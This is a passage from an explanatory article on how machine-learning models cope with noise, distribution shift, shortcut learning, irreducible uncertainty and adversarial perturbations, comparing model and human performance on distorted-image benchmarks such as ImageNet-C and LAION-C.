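# How machine learning models cope with noise, randomness and events that fit no learned pattern

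## What noise, changed conditions and unpatterned events are

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The result is a model, a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or the next word. Models sort images, forecast the weather, read X-rays and steer cars. They generally do well on inputs that resemble their examples, but they are less reliable when the input is noisy, when conditions change after training, or when something happens that nothing in the examples pointed to. Researchers disagree about how much of that unreliability is a defect of learned models and how much any forecaster would share.

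### What training guarantees

Suppose a developer has n examples, each pairing an input x with its right answer y. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong the model f is on one example (in the simplest version, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one). Training is a search for the version of f that makes the average loss small:

(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this average is a stand-in for the average over the whole training distribution, which is the population of examples, with their frequencies, that the sample came from. The developer wants that second average to be low, but nobody can compute it directly. With enough examples, the stand-in comes close to it. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds that a low training average leads to a low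 average in use only if the inputs still come from the same distribution.

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the conditions of use. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. A low average error on photographs does not guarantee a low error on paintings, as a short proof shows in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. The proof compares two possible worlds that differ only in the correct outputs for a set of inputs that occur in use but never in training, and they differ on every input in that set. Both worlds produce identical training data, so any learning method returns the same model in both, however many training examples it receives, and in at least one world that model is wrong within the set.

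The proof allows the second world to differ from the first in any way, but real differences are rarely so extreme. Paintings of bikes, for example, look something like bikes. The result therefore gives no reason to expect failure in any particular case. It means only that when a model succeeds on unfamiliar inputs, it does so because it happened to learn something the old and new conditions share, which minimising average error did not require.

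### Four situations that look alike

Many model failures look the same from the outside, with an unusual input leading to a wrong output, but they can have at least four different causes.

Noise is random variation that carries no information about the right answer. An everyday example is the crackle on a bad phone line. The words are familiar to the listener and are still present under the crackle.

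In distribution shift, the conditions themselves change. A driver who learned in Britain and rents a car in France can see the road clearly, and most of their habits carry over, but a few are exactly wrong. Zhao separates shifts by what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same, as with the paintings. In concept shift, the rule linking input to answer changes, as it does for the British driver at a roundabout. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training distribution never, or almost never, contained.

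Other events are rare but follow known laws. Few people have watched a full glass fall from a tenth-floor balcony, yet anyone can say roughly what will happen, because gravity works the same there as at the kitchen table. Examples of such events are scarce, which limits a predictor that relies on them alone but not one that can apply the law.

The last category is unpatterned events. Some have no pattern at all, such as lottery draws, where even a century of past results doesn't help predict the next one. The term also covers new events, such as shoppers' behaviour on the first day of an unprecedented tax. That behaviour may well follow a pattern, but the pattern doesn't appear in past data.

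Random noise differs from adversarial inputs, which somebody has searched for because they make the model fail, although this well-known weakness of neural networks is often classed as noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares how far each must move an image to change its label. Treat the image as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in the file. The classifier divides this space into regions, one per label, and an attacker moves the image along the shortest path to the nearest border. Random noise moves it in an arbitrary direction, which in a space with very many dimensions is almost parallel to the border, so the image has to move about √d times as far before its label changes. For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, d is 150,528 and the factor is roughly 390. The result holds if the border does not curve too sharply,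 and experiments on the deep networks of the time matched it closely.

Randomness protects a network much less once an attacker can search even a little. An attacker confined to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions still needs a disturbance only about ten times the size of the smallest one that would fool the network. So a network that a tiny malicious change can fool may be quite safe against ordinary random noise, and weakness against one is poor evidence of weakness against the other.

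### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an influential account of why models fail under changed conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorts new pictures with the same layout, but when the experimenters move the shapes to other corners, it drops to random guessing because it had learned the shapes' positions and nothing useful about the shapes themselves.

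Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested levels. The widest level contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer star if any pixel is white", which is true of both stars and moons. The second level contains only the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these fit by chance and fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is called overfitting. The third level contains the rules that also pass the ordinary test, in which a developer sets aside a random part of the data and scores the model on it. At least three rules for telling stars from moons pass this test: judging by shape, counting white pixels (moons are smaller), and looking at location. The innermost level is the intended rule, shape, which still works when location and size change. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails under other conditions because it relies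 on a feature other than the intended one.

Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location. People find shape obvious because they expect it to matter. A network's design also affects which features it learns. The network in the example had every unit connected to every pixel. According to the paper, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

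Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, point out that the usual safeguard, a test set from the same distribution as the training data, can measure overfitting but misses shortcuts, which show up only on data of a kind not yet seen. They trained a deep network on handwritten digits whose colour gave away the answer. It scored 0.999 on new coloured digits and 0.384 on ordinary ones. The one warning sign was that a far simpler model, with hardly any capacity to represent shape, came within 0.029 of the deep network on the coloured digits, which suggests the task had become too easy.

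The same thing happens with real data. Image classifiers have recognised cows by the grass under them, and hospital models have relied on marks that identified the hospital. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes driving models that learn by imitating a human driver. A driver's action is nearly always the same as the one just before, so copying the last action gives a low loss on recorded drives. On the road, a car that does this stops at a red light and stays there when the light turns green.

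Rats and students also take shortcuts, according to Geirhos and colleagues. In one maze experiment, rats that seemed to tell fine shades of colour apart turned out to be smelling the paint. A student who memorises a history book can beat a classmate who understands it if the exam is multiple choice. The rat story rests on a personal communication and the student is hypothetical, so these examples are more illustration than evidence, but they are still a good reason not to treat shortcuts as unique to machines.

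### Uncertainty that no predictor can remove

Irreducible uncertainty is what remains for even the best predictor, given the information available. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance has not made a mistake when the coin lands tails. But this uncertainty depends on what the predictor knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example that a predictor that knew the coin's full physical state could beat chance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the practical point that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. Chaotic systems limit prediction even when their laws are fully known, because tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.

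Specialists call irreducible uncertainty aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, but they disagree about where to divide the two. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats the division as relative to the chosen class of models, so a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the errors of a too-simple model, which no amount of data would fix, count as aleatoric. Counting them that way would be far too lenient when judging models, since errors caused by a model's simplicity could be excused as chance. Defining aleatoric uncertainty as what no model could remove given the same information avoids this problem.

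*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds to the usual pair a third kind of uncertainty, which no amount of data from the conditions of use can remove but a single sample from elsewhere can. The example of the stars and moons is much the same. A million more pictures with the old layout would not settle the choice between shape and location, but one star in the top left corner would go a long way towards settling it.

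Where uncertainty remains, the most a model can do is give accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 10% happen one time in ten. Calibration alone doesn't make predictions informative. Answering 50% to every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict the next one. Calibration on the training distribution may also not hold when the distribution shifts. Zhao explains why for classifiers that turn raw scores into percentages with the standard softmax formula. The formula only compares the known classes with each other, so a picture of something else still gets percentages that add up to 100, and one of them can be very high.

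### Three positions

One school holds that learned models are brittle pattern-matchers, and *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides recent support for this view. It tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 well-known riddles and on versions with a few words changed so that the trick disappeared. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles, while a hundred people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version.

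All nine ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, and that probably matters a good deal. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a test on deeply nested sentences, switching it on raised Claude's score on hard questions about implausible sentences from 15.6% to 60.8%, though many errors remained. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) responds differently, arguing that many such failures have close analogues in people, whose reasoning also varies with the content of a problem.

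Researchers who disagree expect more varied data and larger models to remove most of the brittleness, and results in vision give them strong support. Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 human judgements on distorted and otherwise unfamiliar images. They found that the best models did better than people on most of the image sets, though the models made different mistakes. The best models also matched or slightly beat people on *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of synthetic distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data.

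However, wider data has held up better as a remedy than larger models. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. Model size correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On pictures of cars with two misleading cues at once, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of pictures correlated at 0.05 with model size and 0.41 with training-data size. Careful data selection helped by up to 25 percentage points at similar scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that gains against adversarial inputs grow only logarithmically with the amount of training data. Shortcuts also remain an open problem in language models. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton,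 Picard and colleagues (2026) reduce them by rewriting each input with the misleading cue changed and averaging the answers. But they prove that the ideal weights for that average depend on the training distribution and generally cannot be worked out from the finished model and unlabelled test data.

A third view is that much of what looks like a blind spot is uncertainty that no predictor can escape. The clearest case is an arbitrary fact, such as the birthday of someone the training text mentions only once. No rule connects names to birthdays, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives an error bound for such facts that applies to any learning algorithm. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already shown, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that a suitably calibrated language model must produce false statements of this type at a certain rate after its initial training. Their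 argument gives no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, where there is a pattern to learn. It also does not show that a confident wrong birthday is unavoidable for a system that could have answered "I don't know".

### Three questions to ask of a failure

These views conflict less than they seem to, because each fits only some of the four situations. Working out which situation an actual failure belongs to requires answering three questions.

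An event counts as having a pattern if the model could have found one using the information it had. By this test, a glass falling from a balcony has a pattern and a lottery draw does not.

An error rate alone doesn't show whether a model missed a pattern or the task is hard. Comparing the model with people or another method on the same inputs can help. If they all fail equally, that suggests the task is hard, although a better method might still succeed. If people or a physics-based program succeed where the model fails, the inputs contained a pattern that the model missed.

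A model can be judged on whether it signals that its answer may be wrong. It can do so by giving the answer a low probability or by triggering a fallback, which is an action a system takes when its output is considered unreliable, such as stopping or asking a person. This test applies even to a lottery, where the best a model can do is give every ticket the same tiny probability, so naming the winning numbers with 90% confidence is an avoidable error.

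## Image recognition when random noise is added to the picture

Random noise changes an image's pixel values without changing what the picture shows, so human performance is a natural standard for judging networks. In the late 2010s, networks failed to recognize many noisy images that people could. The best models have since caught up with people on most tests of this kind, but they still make different mistakes.

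### People and networks on the same noisy pictures

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues gave people and networks the same distorted photographs to classify. The photographs showed 16 kinds of animal or everyday object, including dogs, chairs and trucks. The researchers altered them in twelve ways, most of them at several strengths. Uniform noise, for example, adds a random amount from a fixed range to each pixel, and a wider range hides more of the picture. Other changes blurred the photographs, rotated them or lowered their contrast.

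Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of patterned noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The brief view and the flash were meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, which had no equivalent in the networks. Most experiments used five or six people, and all the experiments together produced 82,880 trials. The three networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, had been trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 labels include more than a hundred breeds of dog. The experimenters added up the scores for all the breeds to get a single score for "dog".

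People and networks did about equally well on changes of colour. People were more robust to every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for uniform noise, blur or rotation. The networks also gave a narrower range of answers as the pictures got worse. ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost any picture with strong uniform noise, while people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

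The obvious remedy was to train on noisy pictures, so the researchers trained a separate copy of another network, ResNet-50, on each distortion. Each copy then beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, which showed that the network's design did not prevent it from coping with noise.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels pure black or pure white, and to a human eye the result looks much like uniform noise. But a network trained on either kind of noise scored at about chance on the other. Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on eight distortions that included only one of these two kinds of noise. It did well on all eight but got only 11 to 14% right on the missing kind. Guessing would have scored 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

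The experiments do not establish the cause. One plausible explanation is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels unchanged, so a network can learn to ignore the extreme values and use the rest. This approach does not work against uniform noise, which changes every pixel slightly.

This is a covariate shift, which the ordinary test would not have revealed. The comparison with people has some gaps. Nobody measured people on salt-and-pepper noise, and the claim that they would cope with it rests on informal comparisons. People also have a lifetime's experience of seeing in rain, snow and bad light, though hardly anyone has practised on these exact distortions. People and networks both had to pick one of the 16 categories, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network would have indicated uncertainty if it could.

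### Texture and outline

A second paper from largely the same group, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), offers an explanation for the fragility. The researchers argue that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the usual design for image recognition at the time, recognised objects mainly by their surfaces, such as fur or feathers, while people go by shape. The two strategies give the same answer on an ordinary photograph, so the researchers made pictures in which they conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the manner of another, to produce, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant.

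Ten people and four networks classified 1,280 such pictures. The instructions favoured neither cue and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of participants, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still showed a substantial preference for shape. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, but that doesn't explain why people favoured shape and the networks favoured texture.

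Texture is a shortcut in the sense defined earlier, and it works very well on ImageNet. The paper demonstrates this with BagNets, networks that process only small patches and cannot relate distant parts of a picture. A BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Since such small patches are enough for that score, training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn what a whole animal looks like.

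Noise obscures texture before shape. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. Two neighbouring hairs in a cat's fur might differ by 0.05, but the noise in the difference between two single pixels has a standard deviation of 0.14, nearly three times the difference between the hairs. If the whole cat is 0.05 brighter than the wall behind it, averaging 100 pixels on each side of the outline cuts the noise in that comparison to 0.014, and the cat stands out clearly. Averaging over neighbouring hairs doesn't help in the same way, because it removes the fur pattern along with the noise.

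To test whether reliance on texture was the problem, Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet photograph with the brushwork and colours of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Restyling keeps an object's outline but removes the surface texture that would identify it. The BagNet with 9-by-9 patches reached only 10.0% accuracy on these pictures, even after training on them. ResNet-50 trained on the restyled pictures classified by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, up from 22%, which showed that the preference for texture had come from the training pictures and not from the network's design.

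The retrained network was also more robust to most of the distortions in the human experiments, including uniform noise, although it had not been trained on any of them. In some cases it matched or outperformed people. Blur was the exception, and the paper suggests that training with the paintings had made the network depend on sharp edges.

### Measuring robustness with ImageNet-C

Tests of a few distortions in one laboratory are weak evidence about robustness in general. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test pictures, each at five levels of severity. Three are kinds of random noise, and the rest include blur, snow, fog, changes in brightness and blockiness from heavy file compression.

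Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. The test therefore divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the share of pictures that the network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be the same share for AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ A(1, c) + A(2, c) + … + A(5, c) ]

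and researchers usually quote it as a percentage. If a network's error rates at the five severities add up to 300 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 400, its corruption error is 75. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

By this measure, progress on clean pictures had only partly carried over to corrupted ones. ResNet-50 got 23.9% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made about 55% as many mistakes. Its mean corruption error was 76.7, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100, and its error on Gaussian (bell-curve) noise was 80. SqueezeNet, a small network, was slightly better than AlexNet on clean pictures but slightly worse on corrupted ones, with a mean corruption error of 104.4.

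A network that is better on clean pictures starts from a lower error rate, which lowers its corruption error even if noise harms it just as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term in the numerator and denominator to measure only the error that corruption adds. On that version they found almost no improvement between AlexNet and the ResNets, even though accuracy had risen over those years.

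ImageNet-C also gives a harder test of the texture account, because the restyled pictures contained none of its corruptions. Hendrycks ran it on three versions of ResNet-50 for Geirhos and colleagues:

| Training pictures | Mean corruption error | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 56.6 |
| Restyled pictures only | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 79.0 |
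| Both | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 57.8 |

Training only on restyled pictures improved results on noisy images, as expected from the texture account, but worsened results on blur and brightness changes so much that the mean across all corruptions got slightly worse. Accuracy on clean photographs also fell, from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both restyled and original pictures improved results on 13 of the 15 corruptions and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only about 1.5 percentage points.

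So a preference for shape can't fully explain robustness. If it did, the network trained only on restyled pictures should have done at least as well as the one trained on the mixture. Part of the gain from the mixture may come from its wider variety of pictures, and these results can't separate the two effects. For random noise specifically, the texture explanation still looks good.

### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial inputs

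Random noise has to change a picture much more than an adversarial perturbation does before the label changes, but the two kinds of failure can have a common cause. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that they do, calling them "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". A short calculation shows how a model can have a modest error rate in noise and still have an adversarial input very close to the original picture.

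Take a picture whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and add to each value an independent random amount with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Assume that near this picture the border between the right label and a wrong one is flat, and lies at a distance r. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the border can carry the picture across. That part is a single random number with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many pixels there are. The network makes an error when the number exceeds r, so

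error rate = 1 − Φ(r / σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. For an error rate of 1%, r / σ has to be 2.33, which puts the border about 0.23 away.

For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, a typical noise vector has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The network's answer stays the same for 99% of random changes of that length, yet a change of length 0.23 in the worst direction alters it. Spread evenly over the picture, the smaller change shifts each value by 0.0006, which is less than a fifth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels and too small for anyone to see.

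The border moves away surprisingly slowly as the error rate falls. Even at one error per million noisy copies, the distance r is only about 0.48. A network could therefore pass any realistic test in noise and still be easy to attack.

If the model's decision boundary is flat, even a small error rate on noisy images is good evidence that an adversarial input lies nearby, but a nearby adversarial input is only weak evidence that the model will make errors on noisy images.

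The distance from a picture to the nearest error depends partly on the shape of the border between the images the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. If all the errors lay outside a huge sphere centred on the picture, the network could have an error rate of 1% with no error closer than about 39. Real networks probably don't have a border like that, since Fawzi and colleagues found that the networks of their time behaved much as they would if the border were nearly flat.

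If Ford and colleagues are right, making networks harder to attack should also make them better at handling ordinary corruption. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing made a network's labels considerably more stable when pictures changed in small everyday ways, such as a slight tilt or a shift in brightness, even though attackers had already learned to get around it. Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence against adversarial inputs consider testing it on sets such as ImageNet-C.

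### Noise as a remedy

Developers can also use noise in training, by adding new random noise to each picture every time it is used and keeping the label the same. The network then has to classify many noisy copies of each picture correctly, which tends to move the boundary between labels away from the original picture.

In the results above, networks trained on one kind of noise performed excellently on that kind but could barely handle another. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe similar findings from earlier research, in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types, and training on noisy pictures sometimes made networks fit their data poorly. They discourage developers from training on the ImageNet-C corruptions because the test is meant to represent unforeseen conditions.

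Randomised smoothing uses noise when the network is in use as well as during training. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system makes many copies, adds different Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee for this procedure that holds for any underlying network. Let p_A be the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the chance that it gets the runner-up. No change to the picture with a length below

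R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can alter the winning label. Here Φ⁻¹ runs Φ backwards, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Engineers call R the certified radius.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.25/2 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. If the split is 99% to 1%, R rises to 0.58.

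With σ at 0.1 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the formula gives 0.23, exactly the distance to the flat border in the earlier calculation. The two match because a flat border is the worst case. Among all borders that give 99% of noisy copies the right label, it makes the vote drop fastest as someone moves the picture in the worst direction. The proof calculates how far the picture can move in that case before the vote reaches 50%, and any other network with the same vote must be at least as stable. The guarantee therefore holds for a border of any shape, while the earlier calculation assumed a flat one. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network.

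In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so the system must estimate it. If 1,000 noisy copies of a picture all get the same label, a developer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, that certifies a radius of about 0.62, but it requires running the network 1,000 times for one picture. When the vote is too close, the system can decline to answer, an option the networks in the human experiments did not have.

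The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, and the label may still be wrong. A change of length 0.62, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by less than half a brightness step, so fog, blur or a rotated camera will usually fall far outside the radius. Raising σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides more of the picture and makes the vote less decisive. The network must also classify noisy pictures well, so developers normally train it on the same kind of noise.

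### Newer models and stranger distortions

Models trained on very large collections of web images do far better on ImageNet-C, but it is hard to tell how much of that is robustness, because those collections include many grainy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs. *LAION-C* reports that a search of LAION-400M, a widely used web collection, easily found examples of the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C is therefore less of an out-of-distribution test for these models than for networks trained on clean photographs.

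LAION-C, a benchmark for image recognition models, uses six distortions so artificial that they were unlikely to appear even on the web. Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of a similar colour. Glitched shifts horizontal strips sideways and separates the colour channels. Vertical lines redraws everything in short coloured strokes. Geometric shapes and stickers each cover the picture with clutter, and luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares. None of these is random noise in the narrow sense, so the benchmark is broader in scope than the 2018 experiments.

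The set has 273 photographs in each of 16 categories. Each photograph appears in all six distortions at five strengths, for a total of about 131,000 images. Nineteen people judged 600 images each, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one, more than ten times as long as in 2018. They earned a bonus for doing well. The researchers also tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

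The best model overall, a large network called EVA-G, averaged 67.5%. The best human result was 55.2% and the average person scored 47.0%. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. A ResNet-50, the same design that featured in the older experiments, managed 19.9%. The table gives accuracy for each distortion, with the best model picked separately in every row:

| Distortion | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
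|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best person clearly beat the best model only on mosaic images, and matched it on glitched images. On images with vertical lines, the best model had a small lead on average, but people beat every model when the distortion was strongest. The average person did worse than the best model on all six types of distortion.

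The models' lead on stickers and geometric shapes may partly reflect a shortcut. At the highest strength, the clutter covers more than 90% of the object, and *LAION-C* suggests that some models get the answer from what remains visible of the background, much as a model might recognise cows by the grass under them.

The researchers also trained one model on these distortions to find out how much information survived them. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Both results are far above the best person's, so the pictures contained much usable information that neither people nor the models without this training had found. A model that matches people may therefore still be missing much of the information in a picture.

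### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different pictures. The usual measure of overlap is error consistency, κ, which compares how often two observers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. If each gets 80% right, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. In the *LAION-C* experiments, κ between people and models rarely got much above 0.4, about the same as for older models on other pictures. Models had become much more accurate, but their errors were no more like people's.

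Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that such averages mix very different situations. A blur setting of 5, for example, is not comparable to a noise setting of 5. They used the human judgements from the 2021 vision comparison to put 65 distortion settings on a common scale, based on how much each lowered human accuracy. They put settings where people did no better than guessing in a separate group, because agreement between guessers means nothing. They then compared models with people separately on moderately hard and very hard pictures.

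On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design that splits a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. On very hard pictures the order reversed. The convolutional networks' error consistency with people was fairly high under mild uniform noise but fell almost to zero under strong uniform noise. This fits the idea that convolutional networks rely on texture. While some texture survives, a network that relies on it will often get the same pictures wrong as people do, but once the texture is gone, the network has little information it can use. Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but they also note that differences in training could be responsible.

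Models trained on pictures and text together were the most human-like at both levels of difficulty, but people's answers matched each other more closely than any model's answers matched theirs. When one person misreads a noisy picture, that mistake predicts another person's response better than it predicts a model's.

*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026), by Caglar, Mediano and Lin, examines how performance breaks down rather than where. The paper treats each observer, human or machine, as a channel that turns pictures into answers and loses information in the process. From the pattern of confusions, such as how often a cat is mistaken for a dog and how often for a truck, the researchers estimate how much information the observer needs to keep its errors within a given limit. They then plot the information needed against that limit. A gentle curve means performance declines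 gradually as information runs short, while a sharply bent one means it holds up for a while and then collapses.

As noise increased, accuracy fell along a steeper and more sharply bent curve in most of the 18 networks tested than in people, even where accuracy was about the same. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, did not differ significantly from people in accuracy, but its curve differed significantly in both steepness and bend. The vision transformers' curves, however, were no more sharply bent than the human ones. Training on noise raised accuracy and made it fall more gradually than it does in people. The human data come from the 2018 and 2021 experiments. Most of the networks are several years old, so the findings may not extend to current models.

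For someone relying on a model, how it fails can matter as much as how often. A driver in thickening fog sees gradually less and usually knows it. If a network's accuracy holds steady as noise increases and then drops suddenly, its operator has less warning, unless the network can detect that the picture has deteriorated.

### Naming the distortion

Most noise tests measure whether a model can identify the object in a picture. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, can identify what is wrong with the picture. The researchers applied 27 kinds of distortion at five strengths to 100 photographs, which gave 13,500 questions. The model sees only the damaged picture and picks one of four answers, each naming a distortion and its strength. One wrong answer always has the right distortion at the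 wrong strength, and another has the wrong distortion at the right strength.

The best of 18 models, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, scored 61.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model tested, scored 51.6%. Goyal and colleagues conclude that these models still have a major weakness in perceiving low-level image damage.

The human results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the task itself. Three people with more than a year of professional experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions. Their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time, but they often disagreed, and individually they averaged 60.2%, slightly below the best model. With so few people and questions, the majority vote's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59.4% to 71.5%, a range that includes the best model's score. The best model did about as well as the experts,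 but most of the others, including GPT-5.4, did clearly worse.

The researchers ran five models both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, and four did worse with it. Larger models did not always do better either, as one with 35 billion parameters scored below the one with 27 billion. The kind of damage to the image mattered more. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 66% on impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and below 27% on the marks left by noise-removal software.

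On DistortBench, GPT-5.4 got 38.4% of the questions right at the faintest level of damage and 72.9% at the strongest. A system that used it to decide when a picture was too poor to trust would therefore probably do best on the worst pictures, which matter most. But DistortBench counts an answer as wrong if it names the right distortion at the wrong strength, so a model with a low score may still have noticed the damage. The test also doesn't measure whether noticing damage makes a model less confident about what the picture shows.

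## Coin flips, random labels and pictures of nothing

Researchers have tested models on noisy photographs that still show a cat or a truck, and also on material with no pattern, such as randomly assigned labels, images of static and sequences of coin flips. Nobody can beat chance on the patternless material, so a low score there is not a flaw in the model. It is a flaw if the model gives a confident answer about such material, or if its choices follow a visible pattern when someone has asked for random ones.

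### Fitting labels drawn at random

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. One frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". They then trained ordinary image networks on these pictures without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled pictures and 9.78% on new ones, where guessing scores 10%. With the true labels, the same network scored 85.75% on new pictures.

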